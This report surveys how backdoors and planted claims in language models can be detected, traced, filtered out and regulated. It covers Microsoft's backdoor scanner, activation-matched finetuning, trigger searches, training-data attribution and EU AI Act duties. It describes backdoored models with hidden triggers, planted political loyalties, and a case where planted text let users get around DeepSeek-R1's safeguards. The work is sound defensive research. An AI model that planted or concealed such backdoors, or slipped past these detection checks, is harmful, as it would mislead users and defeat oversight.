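Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it by asking questions, as the large audits of Russian propaganda did. But the tester has to think of the right subject, and audits from the outside have missed narrow planted loyalties. The blog post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. One reason is that models already contain countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, an instruction to respond in Spanish at the start of a prompt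 changes the output much as a trigger would. A search for anything unusual would produce many false alarms.

To compare a model's answers across languages, as Waight and colleagues did for China, testers need a subject to ask about but not a specific false claim to check. The comparison won't reveal a slant that is the same in every language.

Another approach is to compare a suspect model with one that testers believe is clean. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train the clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never set off the hidden behaviour, so the clean model does not learn it. They then give both models a much wider range of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs. Prompts near the top may point to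 the hidden behaviour, even if none contains the exact trigger.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 for this model, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores 0.18. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, the method scored 0.54 or 0.30, depending on how they measured the difference, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

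The method needs the suspect model's weights and a set of test prompts that comes close to the hidden subject. The researchers made this easier by adding a few such prompts by hand. The method also needs a comparison model without the same manipulation. It is reasonable to assume one exists if somebody altered a single published model, but less so if planted web text got into several developers' training data.

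### Scanning for backdoors

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate text under 510 different settings. The output often includes some of the planted examples, with the trigger.

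The scanner then collects fragments that recur in this output and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. If a fragment is a real trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less random, and the answer differs sharply from the normal one. If a fragment changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five. The models had up to 14 billion weights. The paper describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner cannot examine a model that people can reach only through a company's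 servers, and it works best when a trigger produces a fixed response.

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which concentrates the planted examples. A model may memorise a few hundred documents less strongly if they are scattered through a pretraining set. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorisation, even though the model had been fine-tuned.

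Hughes and colleagues tested ways to find a planted trigger for someone who has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model. The most successful method was the simplest, which was to try about 24,000 tokens one by one and rank them by how often each set off the behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves. A real tester's list might not include it, especially if it is a phrase of several words. More sophisticated searches never found the trigger, but they did find other strings that made the model misbehave.

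This kind of search does not work when a model has no trigger. Some of the models wrote negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt was about him. Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest attack in their collection to detect, because a tester who does not already suspect a slant against him has nothing to search for. A false claim about Talvorin that appears in ordinary answers would present the same problem.

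### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for patterns linked to a planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) does this for two models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some patterns distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Suppressing certain patterns stopped the switch, but the patterns that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the behaviour. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, but a real tester would not.

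Finding the trigger from the behaviour is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

For loyalties without a fixed trigger, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests looking for signs that a model evaluates whether to help a particular person or government, even when it ends up not helping. This is a proposal for research, not a working test.

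### Tracing an answer to its source

When a model makes a suspicious claim, an investigator may want to find the training text behind it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of a model's training data for passages that match its output word for word. This requires the full training set, which few developers publish. Exact matching also works less well when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming parts of a program broke long matches into short fragments that many other files shared.

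Tools that search by meaning can cope with some rewording. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained models on invented encyclopedia articles and tried to find the article behind each answer. Their tool ranked the right article among the top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best existing search method. The tool needs a collection of candidate documents to search.

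A document that supports an answer may not be the one that caused it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure influence more directly in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They adjust a model slightly towards an answer and slightly away from it, then look for the training texts whose probabilities change most. They still call identifying the data that most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem". The task is easier for fine-tuning data because there is much less of it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) presents a method for tracing unwanted answers to individual fine-tuning examples, and even particular words in them.

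Tracing is also easier when the claim came through search, because the investigator has the retrieved pages. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) identified more than 90% of planted documents for nearly all the models tested. But no tracing tool can establish why someone wrote a page. If a tool traces a claim about Talvorin to 300 comments, an investigator still has to work out whether a hired marketer or 300 mistaken patients wrote them.

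### Who can check what

A customer can test a model on the tasks it needs. A pharmacy chain could ask its help desk software for 300 pain-relief plans for patients taking Talvorin and have a pharmacist read them. If none recommends ibuprofen, the software probably recommends it for fewer than 1% of similar requests (3 ÷ 300, by a common statistical rule). The chain should include its own name in some of the prompts, because an attacker could have chosen that name as the trigger. It should also repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. If a false claim appears, turning off web search can help show whether it comes from the model's weights or from a retrieved page.

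An outside researcher can run broader tests than a customer, covering many subjects and languages. If the model is closed, the researcher can examine only its output. If the weights are open, the researcher can also scan for backdoors and compare internal activity. If the developer has published the training data as well, the researcher can search it for the text behind a claim the model makes.

A developer can do all of this on its own models and compare a suspect version with earlier ones. If it suspects particular documents, it can train two small models, one with those documents and one without, and compare how they perform whole tasks. This gives the best evidence of whether the documents caused the problem, although a small model may not behave like a large one. The developer's advantage depends on having complete records. As Hughes and colleagues point out, an attacker may have deleted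 the planted data, which would leave the developer with only the model to examine.

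## How can manipulation be prevented and repaired, and who has to do it?

Planted claims are best stopped before training, because a developer who has only the finished model to examine may never find them. Researchers and officials have proposed defences for every stage between a web page and an answer, but they have measured how well only a few of these work. Most of those measurements concern late stages, after the planted text has got through. The law adds little protection so far. The EU rule that names data poisoning does not apply until December 2027, and it will probably not cover most chatbots.

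### Where the text is published

Graf and colleagues suggest that websites require an account before anyone can comment, limit how often a visitor can post, and flag comments that repeat each other. Most of the pages with comments in their sample run on WordPress, so stricter default settings there could protect most of them. An attacker could still register accounts and have a language model word each comment differently. These measures would make an attack harder but not impossible, and nobody has tested them against a real one.

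Website owners already remove spam because it annoys their readers, but they have much less reason to check whether a polite comment about a blood-pressure tablet is true. A blogger who checked such comments would be working unpaid to protect AI companies and their users, and an abandoned blog has nobody to check them.

Preprint servers could stop some false papers with little effort. A moderator who read the papers on bixonimania, the invented eye disease, would have seen that they were a joke. But a serious forger would leave no such clues, and detailed checks would delay honest researchers, for whom speed is one of the main reasons to post a preprint. Screening would probably not have prevented the first false answers either, since the chatbots seem to have found the disease in blog posts.

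Carlini and colleagues suggested two defenses against false edits timed to land just before a snapshot of Wikipedia. One is to copy articles in random order, which makes it hard to predict when a given article will be copied. The other is to hold the snapshot back until volunteers have had time to correct recent edits. Both take few resources, but neither helps when an article cites a propaganda site for months and nobody objects.

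### In the archive

DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl for propaganda, so that developers can remove it before training. One organisation could do the audit and share the results. This would mainly help small developers, who are more likely to rely on public archives and less likely to filter them rigorously.

This kind of audit finds only sources that someone has already identified. The Pravda network publishes on known domains, but a seller's comments about Talvorin would appear on other people's sites. State propaganda also spreads beyond its original sites; official Chinese phrases, for example, appear on ordinary web pages. An auditor who searched carelessly for "Pravda" would also remove long-established newspapers.

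### In the training pipeline

Most filters score a whole page, so they accept or reject a comment together with the article above it. Graf and colleagues propose three changes, but have not tested them:

- Extraction tools could separate comments from the main text, so that developers can drop them or filter them more strictly.
- Developers could flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight in training.
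- Developers could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

Removing every comment from the training data would prevent manipulation through comments, but it would also remove patients' accounts of side effects and readers' corrections. On forums such as Reddit, users write nearly everything, so there is no separate main text to keep.

The simple model of training used earlier gives an idea of what weighting could do. With 300 planted comments calling Talvorin and ibuprofen safe together and 20 honest pages warning against it, the best probability for "safe" was 94%. If the developer gives each comment a tenth of the weight of an honest page, the calculation becomes

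300 × 0.1 = 30

30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60%

At a hundredth of the weight, the probability falls to 13%. In a data void, slightly reducing the weight of comments is therefore not enough, and severely reducing it is nearly the same as dropping comments.

Comparing copies of a page saved at different times could expose a sudden wave of comments on old articles. But honest comments would also show up as new, and if an attacker comments before the first crawl, there is no earlier copy to compare.

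Developers already remove duplicate pages, but in Graf and colleagues' simulation this had no effect on the planted comments, presumably because each one was on a different page. Comparing shorter passages would catch a comment pasted word for word under hundreds of articles, but not 300 versions reworded by a language model.

A filter designed to recognise planted text would need to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider one that catches 99.9% of it. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would then have to get a thousand times as many as far as the filter:

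250 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 250,000

They calculate that this would still be only about 0.0003% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The attack is harder than that small share suggests. If about 4% of posted comments get through the existing filters, the attacker would have to post more than six million comments instead of roughly 6,300, and a campaign of that size would be much easier to notice.

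The loss of honest text may be a bigger problem. If the filter also wrongly rejected one honest page in a thousand, it would discard ten million honest pages from a collection of ten billion to stop an attack of 250 pages.

Some planted data may be impossible to recognise by reading it. Banerjee and Aarne cite the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Those examples were post-training data, so the result does not apply directly to web comments.

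Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep records as well as filter their data. A developer would store the address and collection time of each page, the name of the model that wrote each piece of synthetic text, and a log of every change to the data. Once an investigator had identified a bad source, the developer could use these records to find everything that came from it, though they would not stop an attack. Developers can also add known bad samples to the data to check that their filters catch them. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their measures slow down work, which discourages companies from adopting them.

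### What else a filter removes

A filter that favours official sources can remove a true warning. Suppose the first patients to suffer kidney damage from taking Talvorin with ibuprofen described it on a forum, months before any regulator recognised the danger. A filter that compared their posts with the official leaflet would class the posts as medical misinformation.

The problem is worse where the government controls the press, because the most official-looking sources may be printing government scripts. Dissidents, small religious groups and speakers of minority languages often publish on little-known sites, which a reputation-based filter would rank low.

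Ferentinos and colleagues suggest giving authoritative sources more weight on sensitive topics and less weight to medical pages that rely heavily on low-impact journals. They urge more caution with politics, where they think a model should reflect the actual public debate.

Somebody still has to decide which sources are authoritative. At present this is mostly up to developers, who rarely explain their choices in detail. Governments could set rules, but they have an interest in what chatbots say about them. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test for political bias in the models it buys. They concede, though, that people disagree about what counts as neutral and that official assessments could easily become politicised.

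Filtering by conduct seems safer than filtering by opinion. One operator posting under hundreds of names is evidence of deception, whatever the posts claim. This approach also fits the idea of content integrity, which excludes covert influence but not unpopular views. However, it would miss a persuasive liar who posts under a single name.

Publishing the filtering rules would let people object when a filter removes their writing, but Banerjee and Aarne advise keeping filters secret from attackers. As a compromise, independent auditors could inspect the filters in confidence and hear complaints, although the public would have to trust the auditors.

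### Repairing a trained model

Ordinary post-training is one of the repairs best supported by evidence, although it is not designed as a repair. It removed most of a planted brand preference in larger models but left planted commands in place in AI agents, so developers cannot rely on it.

Targeted repairs do not always work. Corrective training may not restore a model's decisions, and machine unlearning often fails. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest training a model on deliberately misleading prompts and rewarding it for refusing to repeat the falsehoods in them. This method requires knowing which falsehoods to include, and they report no measurements of it.

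DFRLab describes full retraining as the only fix once harmful content is in a model's weights. Going back to a copy of the model saved earlier in training would seldom help with planted pretraining data, because developers usually mix pages in random order. If 300 planted comments are scattered at random, the first will appear on average after 1/301 of the training run, or about 0.3%, so the last clean copy would be almost untrained. Repairing the damage from planted post-training data takes much less work, because the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages on cleaned data.

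### At the moment of answering

Blocking a site that supplies a planted claim does not remove copies on other sites, so Ferentinos and colleagues also propose checking for data voids. The system would look for several authoritative sources on a topic and flag the topic if only little-known sites discuss it.

This check would probably have caught the invented hot-dog championship, but it would also flag honest pages about a rare disease or a village council. It would therefore be better to tell the reader that only one small site supports the claim than to refuse to answer.

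A provider could go further and answer questions about current events only from a fixed list of trusted news outlets. Ferentinos and colleagues would ideally like the provider to pay those outlets. Such a list keeps out most planted pages, but it gives whoever writes it a lot of power over what people read.

Citations help readers check an answer if the cited page exists and supports the claim. Software can verify both, but a planted page would pass this check because it exists and contains the claim.

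Checks on the finished answer work regardless of where a false claim came from. Alber and colleagues built one such check for medical content, though false alarms could limit its use. A simpler check compares the web addresses in a generated program with lists of known scams.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend assuming that the model behind an autonomous agent may be compromised. Operators would monitor the agent, restrict it to narrow tasks, and run it in an isolated system where it can do little damage. These measures can limit the harm from an undiscovered backdoor, but they make the agent less useful and do not repair the model.

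### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which is an attack on a system's training data. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and some that form part of regulated products. A general chatbot that answers a patient's question about Talvorin would probably not count as high-risk.

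Article 15 requires protection against "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover a chief executive who secretly trains a model to serve personal ends.

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

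| Duty | Who must comply | From |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against data poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Protect against data poisoning | Providers of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Publish a summary of training data | Developers of general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
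| Publish a summary of training data | Developers of general-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |

In the EU, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, must summarise their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each summary must name the large public datasets and crawlers the developer used and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies may list fewer. The duty also covers open-source models, and the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

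These summaries could help investigators trace planted text. An investigator who knew which release of Common Crawl a developer had used could search it for the Pravda network's articles. Most summaries so far are too vague for this. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

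More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 in August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No developer had named the websites it crawled, and most of those that used Common Crawl did not give the version. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and another 46 models appear to need one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness.

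| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The grades largely reflect whether a summary would help people enforce their legal rights, such as copyright. They do not measure protection against poisoning. Even a perfect summary could omit nine in ten domains, and a small site built to plant text would probably be among those omitted.

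The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can now demand information, test a model, order changes, impose fines, or have a model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal technical discussions with companies as the preferred first step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

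### Official guidance and the "AI Integrity" proposals

Official guidance on data security is mostly voluntary. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues describes both poisoning attacks and defences against them. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to choose reliable sources, record where data came from, and protect files with hashes and digital signatures. A signature can show that nobody has altered a file since its owner signed it, but not that the original text was trustworthy, so signatures protect better against swapped files than against planted comments.

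Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies will not solve the problem alone and recommend four steps for the US government:

- **Attack exercises.** Intelligence teams would try to break into developers' systems, while specialist companies tried to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two developers would volunteer at first, and large federal contractors might have to take part by the third year.
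- **Voluntary NIST standards.** These would have three levels of protection. The lowest would defend against about ten professionals with $1 million, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.
- **A centre for sharing warnings.** Developers and security agencies would tell each other about attacks. The government would have to give developers legal protection, because existing exemptions from competition law may not cover details of data poisoning.
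- **Research programmes.** Three new programme managers would lead work on detecting manipulated models, securing the systems that train them, and safely using models that nobody can fully trust.

These proposals mainly defend against states and insiders, the attackers Banerjee and Aarne worry about most. Banerjee and Aarne say they do not know how to run a realistic exercise for pretraining poisoning, because a planted behaviour has to survive all the later training. The warning centre may be the most useful step against planted web text, since the same pages can reach several developers at once.

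### Gaps in the rules

Developers have no general duty to report that they have found planted text. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, but the AI Act defines these by the harm they cause, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Planted text that a developer catches before release would probably not count, and a slight slant in millions of answers might not either.

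The public may therefore hear about an attack only if the attacker talks. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, which let users get around the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote.

It is also unclear who would be liable if a patient was harmed after following a planted claim about Talvorin. The person who planted it may be anonymous or abroad. The developer could argue that it took reasonable care, and a pharmacy chain that offered the chatbot that it had no access to the training data. The patient might have to prove where the claim came from, which even the developer often cannot establish.

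A revised EU directive on product liability could make such cases easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and does not require an injured person to prove negligence. Courts would still have to decide whether a false answer makes a chatbot defective.

Open-weight models are the hardest to correct. The AI Office can order a recall, but companies cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. They can publish a repaired version and warn users, but users may never see the warning or may already have built other models from the faulty one.

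### What users and organisations can do

Users can ask a chatbot what evidence supports its answer before they act on it. A patient who is told that Talvorin and ibuprofen are safe together could ask which studies show this. The models tested in *Diagnosing our datasets* usually rejected unsupported medical claims when asked directly about the evidence, but some accepted claims that the question took for granted. It is therefore better to ask whether a claim is true than to ask why it is true.

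Asking a chatbot to check its work can also help with code. When researchers told GPT-4o to verify web addresses, it produced fewer malicious programs, but many remained. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so the results do not show how much ordinary users would gain. The method is weakest in a data void, where the chatbot may find only the planted pages and cite them as evidence.

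For an important decision, people need to check a source outside the chatbot, such as a pharmacist or the leaflet in a medicine's box. A second chatbot is a weaker check because models share many errors. For questions about a government, people who know two languages can ask in both and compare the answers.

Organisations have more ways to protect themselves. Before using an open-weight model, they can compare its hash with the one on the original developer's site, which would expose an altered copy like PoisonGPT. They can limit a chatbot's searches to documents they have approved, and retest it on real tasks after every update. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other. This costs more and may miss a false claim that all the models have learned.

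Organisations should also record which version of a model gave each answer and which pages it retrieved, while protecting users' privacy. If a pharmacy chain discovers that its chatbot has been recommending ibuprofen to people taking Talvorin, it can switch the chatbot off at once, but it will need those records to know which patients to call.
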